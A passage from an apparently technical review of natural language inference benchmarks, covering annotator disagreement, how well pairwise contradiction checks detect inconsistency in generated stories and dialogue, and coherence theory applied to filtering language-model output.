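Careful design removes most of the clues. In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) built a Hebrew benchmark, HEntailment, from existing datasets of questions, summaries and paraphrases. They made contradictions by editing true statements, for example by changing a name or number, and dropped six kinds of edit that a hypothesis-only classifier could spot. Such classifiers scored 41% to 42% on HEntailment, not far above chance, compared with 47% to 58% on a Hebrew translation of MNLI.

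Some benchmarks are also easy for a model that does compare the two sentences. In *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026) trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, on 17 measures of how the words and concepts in a pair relate. It scored 83% on SICK, a 2014 benchmark. On a version of SICK with only the entailment and contradiction pairs, it scored 96%, within two points of RoBERTa. Using these measures is more legitimate than relying on a give-away word, but it falls well short of understanding language in general.

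### When the annotators disagree

SNLI's official label is the one that at least three of five annotators chose. Among the pairs that Bowman and colleagues had five annotators label, all five agreed on 58.3%, and an individual annotator's label matched the official one 89.0% of the time. A model that scores around 90% therefore matches the official label about as often as a single annotator does.

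*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. One pair describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, with the hypothesis that she is listening to music. The official label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Another describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, with the hypothesis that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral, so it's hard to say that there is a right answer.

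The new majority differed from the official label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These pairs were the doubtful cases, and the changes affect only 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MNLI set. Even so, a model that always agreed with the new majority could score at most about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MNLI. Near the top of the scale, a gain of a point or two may mean only that a model has become better at predicting how five particular people labeled each pair.

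Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found this with Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the largest open models. They read 40 of its errors on MNLI and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one, the premise is "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, but the model chose neutral, as did 31 of 100 people. The paper's printed examples come from ChaosNLI, where ambiguity is expected, so the share of debatable errors may be lower elsewhere. When Madaan and colleagues switched to the new majority labels, the model's score on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI rose from 64.0% to 69.7%, which means it still disagreed with the majority on about three pairs in ten.

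It isn't clear why people disagree so much. Part of the reason may be that the ChaosNLI annotators weren't told to assume that both sentences describe the same scene. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues examined 1,000 of the pairs and found that nearly half left it unclear whether the two sentences were about the same thing. Annotators chose neutral more often for those pairs. The researchers also argue that unclear reference makes people confuse contradiction with neutral, but the correlations in their table run in the opposite direction, so this part of the explanation is doubtful.

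Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found that logical words like "not", "few" and "most" explain very little of why people disagree more about some sentence pairs than others. These words change what follows from a sentence. "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "No dogs bark" doesn't imply that no animals bark. If people find such sentences hard to reason about, they should disagree more about them. They did disagree slightly more, but this accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variation in disagreement between pairs, and using 20 features of this kind raised it to 5%. Errors in the program that classified the sentences might explain much of this effect. Choi studied only the low-agreement pairs in ChaosNLI, so logical words could matter more or less in the rest of SNLI and MNLI.

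Annotators can also agree on a label for different reasons, which the label alone doesn't show. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) asked annotators to explain their choices, and some who had chosen the same label gave different reasons for it.

### What the benchmarks can still measure

Developers of large language models have mostly lost interest in NLI scores. Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3 was the only major release up to 2024 whose paper reported one. They thought this was a mistake and tested six Llama and Mistral models on five benchmarks to make their case.

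SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI all separated larger models from smaller ones, as long as the prompt included at least one worked example. Scores rose steadily during the training of a model with 70 billion parameters, but were too erratic to track the progress of one with 8 billion. The researchers found almost no sign that models had gained from seeing the test data in advance. No model reached 70% on ANLI's hardest round, which left room for improvement. That last result is dated, because the models were from 2024 and had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

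More recent F1 scores (where the maximum is 1) come from HEntailment. On 315 of its pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.788 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.728, while two native speakers scored 0.822 and 0.890. Both models are small versions built for speed and low cost, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of current AI. Some of the lost points are also due to the benchmark's automatically generated labels, which the human annotators did not always accept either.

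Madaan and colleagues make a good case that NLI benchmarks can rank language models. But a test can rank models reliably without showing that the best one is good enough for a particular job.

### From a score to a guide

A score of 90% on MNLI is good evidence that a model will match most people's judgment on new pairs of the same kind, in the same proportions. The model can't reach that score from clues in the hypothesis alone, because those clues yield a much lower score. Using the model to guide a language model's outputs changes both the kind of pair it classifies and the proportions.

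The proportions matter more than one might expect. About a third of benchmark pairs are contradictions, because the workers had to write one for every premise. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a model catches 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. On a benchmark, 90% of the pairs it flags will be real contradictions:

(1/3 × 0.90) / (1/3 × 0.90 + 2/3 × 0.05) = 0.90

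Now suppose that only 2% of the sentence pairs in a story conflict. With exactly the same skill, the model will be right about only 27% of the pairs it flags:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

Most of the sentences thrown away by a filter built on this model would be good ones. The real figure could be worse, because the calculation assumes the model makes no extra mistakes on stories, where the same-scene convention often fails.

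Many guides also use a model's probabilities, either by setting a cutoff such as 0.9 or by taking a logarithm, whereas accuracy depends only on which label the model ranked highest. Nie, Zhou and Bansal compared models' probabilities with the share of 100 annotators who chose each label, and found a poor match. Madaan and colleagues found a closer match in newer models, especially large ones, but two groups of people still resembled each other far more than any model resembled people. A contradiction probability of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that 90 people in 100 would see a contradiction.

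Skill on one NLI dataset may not carry over to another. Keinan and Tsarfaty trained six language models on the Hebrew translation of MNLI and tested them on HEntailment. The three that were weakest before this training improved by 0.01 to 0.19, but the three strongest lost 0.26 to 0.29, mostly on neutral pairs. They suspect that translated text is partly responsible. The same-scene convention could be another cause, since the hypothesis in each of HEntailment's neutral pairs comes from a different document. If so, training on MNLI taught the strong models to treat unrelated sentences as connected.

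## Consistency: what comparing sentences in pairs misses

Even if an NLI model judged every pair of sentences perfectly, a guide built on it would still miss some inconsistencies and report others that don't exist. This is because consistency is a property of a whole set of statements, and many guides give the NLI model only two sentences at a time.

### What consistency is

Statements are consistent if they could all be true together, whether or not they are true. "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France" are consistent, though both are false. An inconsistency proves that at least one statement in the set is false, but it doesn't show which one.

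Consistency also differs from giving the same answer to a reworded question. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, report that the question-answering model Macaw answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. Macaw could answer no to every rewording of the last question and still contradict its other two answers.

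To be consistent, a model must sometimes change its answer when a question is reworded. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, asked GPT-4o groups of related questions, some of which replaced a word such as "more" with "less" and so required the opposite answer. GPT-4o answered consistently in only 51.1% of the groups.

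The conflict can also be between two separate outputs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often write proofs with faulty steps that they reject when shown those steps in isolation. A guide that checks one output at a time cannot detect this inconsistency.

### Conflicts that no pair contains

The sentences "Ann is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Cara" and "Cara is older than Ann" can't all be true, because the first two imply that Ann is older than Cara. But any two of them can be true together, so a perfect NLI model would label every pair neutral, and a guide that looks for contradicting pairs would let the text through.

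Checking sentences in threes wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose nine sentences say that person 1 is older than person 2, person 2 is older than person 3, and so on up to person 10, and a tenth says that person 10 is older than person 1. Any nine of these sentences are consistent, but all ten together contradict each other. For any fixed group size, a longer chain would contain a contradiction that the check misses. Checking every possible group soon becomes impractical, since 30 sentences have over a billion subsets.

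Background knowledge sometimes supplies the missing sentence. It is common knowledge that sparrows are birds, so "birds have feet" and "a sparrow does not have feet" already conflict as a pair under NLI's loose standard. But background knowledge doesn't include Ann's age or the many other facts that exist only within a story.

It's unclear how often language models produce conflicts that appear only when three or more sentences are compared together. The largest recent measurement of errors in generated stories, discussed below, also compares passages in pairs, so it would tend to miss these conflicts.

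### Conflicts that disappear when time passes

A third sentence can also explain away an apparent conflict, as in "The door is locked. Mia turns the key. The door is unlocked." An NLI model that compares only the first and last sentences is likely to label them a contradiction, because its training examples are labeled as if both sentences described the same moment. Adding a sentence can never make an inconsistent set consistent. These two sentences were consistent all along because they describe different times, but that information is missing from the pair alone.

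Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, describe a fairy tale in which a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince while asleep. An NLI model that compared only the sleep with the chase would give the original and the summary the same label, even though only the original is consistent.

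### 435 chances to be wrong

A text of 30 sentences has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Suppose an NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction in just 1% of pairs that don't conflict, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a perfectly consistent text is

1 − 0.99⁴³⁵ ≈ 0.987

or about 99%. To get this down to 5%, the model could make only about one such error in 8,500 pairs. Real errors aren't independent, because one unusual sentence can set off several alarms. False alarms would then bunch together in fewer texts, but the average would still be more than four per text.

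A filter that checks each sentence as the language model proposes it has the same problem in a milder form. It compares the 30th sentence with the 29 before it, with a 25% chance of rejecting it even if it is good.

Ahuja and colleagues tried the pairwise method on 414 short stories, half of which contained a planted continuity error. They used an NLI model that scored 91% on MNLI and ran it on every ordered pair of sentences in each story. The method classified 53% of the stories correctly, when guessing would get 50%. On a stricter score that also required locating the error, it got 0.04 out of 1, whereas always answering "no error" got 0.50. The researchers attributed this to false alarms on sentences that are consistent in context.

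### Dialogue NLI, the best case for pairs

Welleck and colleagues had much more success comparing sentences in pairs when they checked a chatbot's replies against the description of its character, which avoids most of these problems.

To train the NLI model, they built a dataset from conversations between people playing such characters. Crowd workers reduced each sentence of the descriptions to a simple fact, such as (I, have pet, dog), and a program matched these facts to lines of dialogue. Two sentences with the same fact counted as an entailment. For contradictions, the program paired sentences whose facts differed in a chosen way, such as "like" versus "dislike" or "short" versus "tall". It also changed numbers, so that three sisters became four. This produced about 310,000 training pairs.

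InferSent, a neural network for comparing sentences, scored 47.0% on the human-checked test pairs after training on SNLI and 90.0% after training on the dialogue data. A version trained on the dialogue data that saw only the hypotheses scored 51.5%, which was still higher than the score of the SNLI-trained model that saw both sentences.

Welleck and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between captions and conversation, but the definition of "contradiction" also changed. They counted two lines as contradictory if the same person was unlikely to say both, such as "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor", although someone could be both. Domain data therefore taught the model both a new kind of sentence and the definition of contradiction that this application needed, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

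For reranking, the researchers used a slightly better NLI model and gave the chatbot 31 candidate replies at a time, ten of which contradicted its character. Reranking reduced how often a contradictory reply ranked first from 32.5% to 9.0% in the test on what the character owns, from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes and dislikes, and from 8.0% to 5.7% for personal attributes. The chatbot also picked the reply from the real conversation slightly more often in all three tests. The tests favoured the NLI model, because the contradictory replies came from the same kinds of rules as its training data.

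People then held 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot. Adjusted for how strict each person was, the share of the chatbot's lines that they marked as contradictions fell from 25% to 16%. That would be a worthwhile gain, but it is uncertain because the standard deviations of the two estimates were eight and six points.

This success depends a lot on the setting. The description has only a few sentences, so there are few chances for a false alarm. Its facts don't change during the conversation, and a reply that conflicts with the description usually conflicts with a single sentence in it. The guide also did not cover contradictions between a reply and the chatbot's own earlier lines.

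### Using the whole text as the premise

An obvious response is to use everything written so far as the premise, instead of a single sentence. The NLI model can then, in principle, detect that Ann, Ben and Cara form a ring, or that Mia turned the key.

Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, studied how to detect when a chatbot contradicts its own earlier lines. They had people write 17,713 dialogues that end in a self-contradiction, and trained RoBERTa to detect these contradictions in two ways. One version took the whole conversation as its premise. The other compared the last line with each earlier line by the same speaker and used the highest contradiction probability.

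| Test dialogues | Whole conversation as premise | One earlier line at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Between people and chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Written by people, with the contradicted lines removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

In the last row, the final line has nothing left to contradict. The model given the whole conversation still predicted a contradiction about two-thirds of the time, so it must have learned what contradictory last lines tend to look like rather than using the earlier lines.

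Both versions performed poorly when contradictions were as rare as they are in practice. In 764 conversations between people and chatbots, 381 of 8,933 lines were contradictions. The better version caught 74% of them, but only 24% of the lines it flagged were contradictions.

Nie and colleagues also used this version to rerank replies from BlenderBot, a leading chatbot of the time. With 40 sampled replies to choose from, the share of chosen replies that the detector flagged as contradictions fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, while the share that human judges flagged fell from 31.8% to 25.6%. Reranking helped, but much less than the detector's own count suggested.

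Newer models make better use of a full text. Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge sets of statements for consistency, either pair by pair or all at once. Their score averages performance on consistent and inconsistent sets and has a maximum of 1. Always answering "inconsistent" scores 0.416.

| Sets of statements | Pair by pair | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about pictures | 0.566 | 0.926 |
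| Sentences based on SNLI | 0.493 | 0.710 |

In the first row, every inconsistent set contains two answers that directly conflict, such as that a desk is brown and that it is pink. A perfect judge of pairs would therefore score 1. GPT-4o scored far lower, largely because the pairwise method marked too many sets as inconsistent. In the second row, some conflicts appear only when three sentences are considered together, for example that a train arrives at 8 or 9, that it doesn't arrive at 8, and that it doesn't arrive at 9.

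Song and colleagues trained a much smaller model on whole sets, and it scored 0.987 and 0.981 on the same tests. But when they trained it on one kind of set and tested it on the other, it scored only 0.432 and 0.508. As with Dialogue NLI, the skill came from the domain data and mostly did not transfer to other domains.

### Combining the pairs with a solver

Another response is to keep the pairwise judgments but not let any one of them decide the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues built a system called ConCoRD that does this for groups of questions. A question-answering model proposes several answers to each question, with a probability for each, and an NLI model estimates how the answers relate. ConCoRD then looks for the combination, with one answer per question, that has the highest product of two things:

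- the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), of every answer it chooses
- a penalty, 1 − *q*, for every entailment or contradiction it violates, where *q* is the NLI model's confidence in that relation

In one of their examples, the model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it assigns probabilities of 0.6 to Tbilisi and 0.4 to Kabul for Afghanistan, and 0.8 to Tbilisi and 0.2 to Batumi for Georgia. The NLI model assigns a 90% probability that Tbilisi can't be the answer to both.

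| Afghanistan | Georgia | Odds multiplied | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 4 = 2.67 | none | 2.67 |
| Tbilisi | Batumi | 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.38 | none | 0.38 |
| Kabul | Batumi | 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.17 | none | 0.17 |

ConCoRD picks the second row. The contradiction means that one answer must be rejected, and the question-answering model's confidence determines which. With many questions there are too many combinations to list, so ConCoRD uses a MaxSAT solver, a program that searches for the choice that minimizes the total weight of the constraints it breaks. Another setting controls how much the NLI model counts relative to the question-answering model.

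On yes-or-no questions about animals and other things, ConCoRD raised the smaller Macaw model's F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 and the share of relevant logical rules that its answers satisfied from 83.5% to 92.0%. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the NLI model with rules collected by hand, the answers satisfied more of the rules (93.4%) but their F1 was lower (0.862), so making answers more consistent doesn't always make them more correct.

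Accuracy on questions about images improved less, by two to five percentage points. The best NLI model varied by task. Of the three tested, the one trained on ANLI was the best on search-engine questions and the worst on the yes-or-no questions. The researchers could not say what makes an NLI model suit a particular problem.

A solver at least partly fixes the false alarm problem, because confident answers can outweigh one mistaken contradiction. If A entails B and B contradicts C, the solver also tends to avoid choosing A and C together, even if the NLI model missed that conflict. But it doesn't help with Ann, Ben and Cara, because the NLI model labels all three pairs neutral, which gives the solver no constraints. Someone would have to supply the rule that "older than" carries over from one pair to the next, as Nye and colleagues did for family relations in their hand-written world model.

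### How often newer models contradict themselves

Contradictions that a guide would have to find are now rare. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had OpenAI's o4-mini look for inconsistencies. Most of those it found were contradictions in facts or timing, but some were other problems, such as sudden shifts in style.

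| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average story length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.54 | 3,724 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the best current ones may do better still.

The true rates could be higher or lower than the table suggests. In 200 test stories with 1,000 planted errors, the checker found 55% of the errors, and 88.4% of its reports were correct. About 0.36 reports per story matched no planted error, which is four times the total it reported for an average GPT-5 story. Some of those reports may have identified real errors, since a language model wrote the test stories too. The checker still did far better than two professional web novelists, who missed most of the planted errors.

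Many of the errors come long after the facts they contradict. On average, a contradiction about geography came 31% of the story's length after the original fact, which is nearly 3,000 words in a story of 9,000. A guide that checks only the last few sentences would miss it. Checking every pair instead would mean about 180,000 comparisons, since a story that long has perhaps 600 sentences. An NLI model with a 1% false alarm rate would then raise about 1,800 false alarms per story, and most of the stories don't contain such an error.

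Some newer systems track the story's state instead. In *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes one scene at a time, and each scene is checked against conditions for what must be true before it, what it must change and what it must leave unchanged. For a scene in which Mia unlocks the door, she must already have the key, and the record of the story's state must show the door as unlocked afterwards. If a scene fails, the system rewrites only the sentences at fault.

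With a target of 3,000 words, the system reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's error rate from 1.07 to 0.13 per 10,000 words, and GPT-5's from 0.31 to 0.07. Each figure comes from only 20 stories, so the GPT-5 result amounts to about two errors without the system and one with it. The DeepSeek result is better evidence, with roughly ten errors without the system and one with it.

### How well newer models find contradictions

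Ahuja and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 76% of their short stories correctly, the same as a group of undergraduates studying English. On stories of about 2,700 words, the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 61%. Models often lost track of who was alive or how much time had passed and reported plot holes that weren't there. Those models are now old, but false alarms also appear in later tests. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o flagged 79% of documents that contradict themselves and 30% of documents that don't.

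High scores on benchmark pairs are weak evidence that a model can find real contradictions. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a language model that checks new passages against a collection of documents. The model scored an F1 of 95.0% on SICK, the 2014 benchmark, but found only 67.4% of a set of real contradictions from Wikipedia, and 53.6% of those that take some reasoning to see.

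The best recent results come from narrowing down the pairs and then judging the remaining ones in context. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for conflicting rules in collections of workplace policies and contracts. One collection had 1,755 clauses, or about 1.5 million pairs. A search method narrowed these to about 31,000 pairs that might conflict, and a small language model screened them. A language model then judged each remaining pair with the five clauses on either side in view, since the next clause often contains an exception that resolves the conflict. In one comparison, including the surrounding text cut false alarms from 29 to 5.

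CLASH had F1 scores between 0.840 and 0.921, while NLI models and prompts containing whole documents scored at most 0.340. The researchers wrote most of the conflicts in the two policy collections themselves, but CLASH also found five real ones, three in a university's regulations and two in a US federal agency's personnel policies.

Sami and colleagues still define a contradiction as a conflict between two clauses. Suppose an employer has three rules: employees must submit an injury form within five days, the form needs a supervisor's signature, and supervisors sign forms only on the first of the month. An employee can obey any two of these rules, but someone injured on the tenth can't obey all three.

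## Coherence: why a good next sentence is usually neither entailed nor contradicted

A text can be consistent without being coherent. Researchers use the word "coherence" so loosely that Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, apologise in a footnote for adding another loose definition. We need a stricter one to see how much of coherence an NLI model can measure.

### Three conditions for a coherent text

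The linguist Tanya Reinhart proposed such a definition in 1980, and *A Novel Computational Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023) turned it into tasks for a computer. Under Reinhart's definition, a coherent text has to meet three conditions.

The first is cohesion, which requires each sentence to link to another, either by referring to something already mentioned ("Dan is nice. Even Su likes him.") or through a connection such as cause or contrast, whether or not a word like "so" marks it.

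The second is consistency, given what we know about the world. In Maimon and Tsarfaty's example of a failure, a speaker says that their father is dead and has therefore decided to smoke a pipe. The sentences link up well, but they are inconsistent because dead people don't make decisions.

The third is relevance to the topic of the whole text. In another of their examples, a chemical spills on the narrator's hand, the professor rushes the narrator to the emergency bath, and the narrator then adds that he is a great musician. This last sentence is cohesive, because "he" refers to the professor, and consistent, because professors can be musicians, but it has nothing to do with the story.

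Maimon and Tsarfaty trained a language model, T5, on five tasks that together cover the three conditions. One was NLI, which covered only consistency. The others were putting shuffled sentences in order, naming the relation between two sentences, linking noun phrases, and spotting an irrelevant sentence. They then trained the model to predict how people rate the coherence of stories written by GPT-3. It matched human ratings 62.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% without the five tasks and 36.8% after training on unrelated tasks such as translation. The test set had only 75 stories, but the pattern held on real emails, reviews and forum answers. NLI was one of the more useful tasks, and accuracy generally rose as the researchers added others.

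NLI can give the same labels to a coherent text and to one whose sentences are consistent but unrelated. Giora (1985), in *Notes towards a Theory of Text Coherence*, compares two short texts that both open with the first man landing on the moon. In one, a boy in Alabama dies of untreated pneumonia, and in the other, there is a fly in the narrator's aunt's soup, which doesn't even taste of chocolate. Both texts are consistent, and both connect their events with the phrase "at the same time". But only the first has a recognisable topic, which Giora describes as the unfair distribution of human resources. In both texts, a perfect NLI model would label the relation between the landing and the other event neutral.

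Giora disagrees with Reinhart, arguing that cohesion is neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence. Suppose someone says that Mary is a smart student, and someone else replies that she has nice handwriting, lives with her uncle and dyes her hair now and then. Every statement is about Mary, but together they have no topic. For Giora, relevance is a relation between a whole set of statements and a topic, so comparing sentences in pairs is even less suited to judging relevance than to checking consistency.

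### What an informative speaker leaves out

The way people converse also gives a positive reason to expect neutral sentences. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation cooperate by trying to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as the listener needs but no more. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a speaker who has just said "I have two cats." Adding "I don't have a cat" would contradict the opening sentence. "I have a cat" would be true but tell the listener nothing new. "One is orange" is consistent and informative, and it is the only one of the three that is neutral towards the opening sentence.

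Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, had put this idea into mathematical form. In their model, the probability that a speaker who has said *x* continues with *y* is proportional to

exp(information in *y* given *x* − cost of *y*)

where longer and more complicated sentences cost more. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* carries no information at all. Suppose that some other sentence of the same length would convey 10 nats, or about 14 bits, which is a modest amount for a sentence. The speaker is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to choose that other sentence, and should almost never say anything that already follows.

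Real people do this much more often. Merrill, Wu and colleagues took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and a question-and-answer site. They used two classifiers to find cases where the first five sentences entail the sixth, then removed mistakes by hand. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one collection of news articles. About 44% of these sentences were repetitions, such as a reviewer insisting that the fruit in a beer was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. In one Wikipedia article, the writer rules out the alternatives for an extinct animal and then names the group it probably belongs to. A filter that accepted only neutral sentences could delete such a conclusion.

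The 2022 theory also produced a test for entailment, which is roughly

score = log p(*y* after *x*) − log p(*y* after *y*)

If *x* entails *y*, saying *y* after *x* should be as redundant as saying *y* twice, so the score should be close to zero. It should be higher for other pairs. Merrill and colleagues calculated it with language models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 on four sets of NLI pairs. The score did help to identify entailment, but entailed hypotheses tended to score higher than the rest, which is the opposite of the prediction. The researchers suspect this is because people often explain something and then state the conclusion, but they can't fully account for it.

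These results weaken the claim that good writers avoid redundancy, but they don't overturn the claim that most good sentences are neutral. Even in the news articles, about 98% of sentences didn't count as entailed, and contradictions are presumably rare in edited text. But a neutral label doesn't show that a continuation is good, because most bad continuations are also neutral, since two sentences picked at random usually are. Grice's requirement of relevance would separate "One is orange" from a remark about the price of copper, but no NLI label represents relevance.

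### How GPT-3's errors were labelled

Mersinias and Mahowald tested whether neutral text is better. They first used SCARECROW, a collection of GPT-3 texts in which people had marked the errors. The texts came from two settings of nucleus sampling, which chooses each token from the most likely candidates that together make up a share *p* of the probability. At *p* = 0.4, the text is predictable and tends to repeat itself. At *p* = 0.96, it is more varied and more likely to drift off topic. Their NLI model was BART trained on MNLI, with the prompt as the premise and GPT-3's text as the hypothesis.

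The table shows how the NLI model labelled each kind of span, in rounded percentages. A span counts as an error if at least half of the annotators marked it.

| Kind of span | Entailment, low randomness | Neutral, low | Contradiction, low | Entailment, high randomness | Neutral, high | Contradiction, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 84 | 3 | 1 | 86 | 12 |
| Correct | 3 | 95 | 2 | 1 | 92 | 8 |
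| Redundant | 29 | 69 | 2 | 7 | 77 | 17 |
| Off-prompt | 0 | 88 | 13 | 0 | 77 | 23 |
| Self-contradictory | 0 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Incoherent | – | – | – | 5 | 64 | 32 |

The labels carry some information. Correct spans are neutral more often than any kind of error, and at low randomness, redundant spans are labeled entailment far more often than correct ones. But most spans of every kind are neutral, including three-quarters or more of those that contradict themselves. One likely reason is that the premise is the prompt, so the comparison won't reveal a conflict between two things GPT-3 wrote itself.

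The published percentages are enough to work out how much a label should change one's opinion of a span. By Bayes' rule, learning that a span is neutral multiplies the probability that it is correct by

(share of correct spans that are neutral) / (share of all spans that are neutral)

This ratio is 0.950 / 0.836 = 1.14 at low randomness and 0.916 / 0.862 = 1.06 at high randomness. If half of all spans were correct, 57% of the neutral ones would be correct in the first case and 53% in the second, so a neutral label is little reassurance. A label of entailment or contradiction is a fairly good warning of an error, because under the same assumption only about 15% of the spans given one of these labels would be correct at low randomness, and about 30% at high randomness.

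Some rows probably rest on very few cases. The percentages at low randomness are consistent with as few as eight off-prompt spans and four self-contradictory ones, so those two rows could change a lot in another sample.

### Requiring GPT-J to stay neutral

In their second experiment, Mersinias and Mahowald used the labels to guide GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. They had it continue 50 prompts from SCARECROW at both levels of randomness under four conditions: no filter, and a filter for each of the three labels.

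1. GPT-J writes a continuation of several sentences.
2. The NLI model compares the first new sentence with every sentence before it. The sentence stays only if its neutral probability is above 0.85 each time.
3. The next sentence goes through the same check. At the first failure, the program throws away that sentence and everything after it, and GPT-J tries again from there.
4. The process stops once the continuation has at least three sentences and more than 256 characters, or after seven failures in a row.

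The filters for entailment and contradiction followed the same steps but required only that the favoured label be more probable than its opposite.

Two students marked errors and rated the texts from 1 to 5. They agreed well, with a correlation of 0.77 between their overall ratings. The analysis used the 326 of 400 texts that both students rated. The table shows how much each filter changed the average rating compared with unguided GPT-J.

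| Filter | Low randomness | High randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.54 (p < 0.05) | +0.70 (p < 0.01) |
| Entailment | Lower, not significant | +0.49 (p < 0.01) |
| Contradiction | Higher, not significant | About the same |

At low randomness, GPT-J's main fault is repetition. Favouring entailment encourages more of it, while even favouring contradiction may help a little by forcing the model to say something else. At high randomness, the main fault is drifting from the prompt. Favouring entailment significantly reduced these off-prompt errors, but it also made the text significantly more redundant. The neutral filter reduced both off-prompt and incoherent errors at high randomness. At low randomness, it produced the least redundant text, though the difference was not significant.

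An improvement of half a point or more on a five-point scale is substantial, but it is less certain than it looks because each condition had only about 41 rated texts. The result at low randomness is also one of six comparisons with the control, and six independent tests at the 0.05 level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. At high randomness, the neutral filter beat the entailment filter by only 0.21 points, which could easily be due to chance.

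The control texts may also have been longer, since they could run to 256 tokens including the prompt, while the filtered texts stopped soon after 256 characters, or about 60 tokens. Shorter texts have fewer chances for errors. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the contradiction filter used the same stopping rule and brought no improvement at high randomness. But comparing the three filters with one another is still safer than comparing any of them with the control.

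It is also puzzling that the neutral filter reduced off-prompt errors, because most off-prompt text in the first experiment was neutral. The strict cutoff of 0.85 may explain some of this, and some off-prompt text may contradict the prompt. The NLI model may also have mislabeled some irrelevant sentences as contradictions, as models trained on MNLI often do because of the same-scene convention. The filter would then have rejected those sentences for the wrong reason. If so, a more accurate NLI model could be a worse guide, because it would correctly label them neutral and let them through. Mersinias and Mahowald didn't test this, but they warn that their sentence pairs lie outside the NLI model's training domain.

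They also did not claim to have built a practical system. They thought the repeated NLI checks would be too slow for large-scale use, and that models trained on human feedback, such as ChatGPT, might benefit less than GPT-J did.

### The same idea five years earlier

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, had already tried to steer a language model towards neutral sentences, also because of Grice. Their system combined a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, with four scorers: one each for repetition, NLI, relevance and word choice. The NLI scorer compared the latest complete sentence with every earlier one and used the worst result:

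score = lowest value of log P(neutral) over all earlier sentences

They checked only whether an earlier sentence entails the new one, not the reverse. A new sentence that entails an earlier one may be adding detail, as when a writer says a man hated broccoli and then says he hated it more than anything else.

To see what each scorer contributed, the researchers had the system continue 100 hotel reviews using one scorer at a time. Crowd workers compared these continuations with the unguided model's. The table gives the share of judgments for and against the guided text, and the average preference, on a scale from −2 to 2, on two specific criteria.

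| Scorer | Better | Worse | Less repetition | Less contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI (neutral) | 39% | 41% | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Repetition | 50% | 27% | +0.63 | +0.30 |
| Relevance | 36% | 42% | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Word choice | 38% | 38% | +0.11 | +0.16 |
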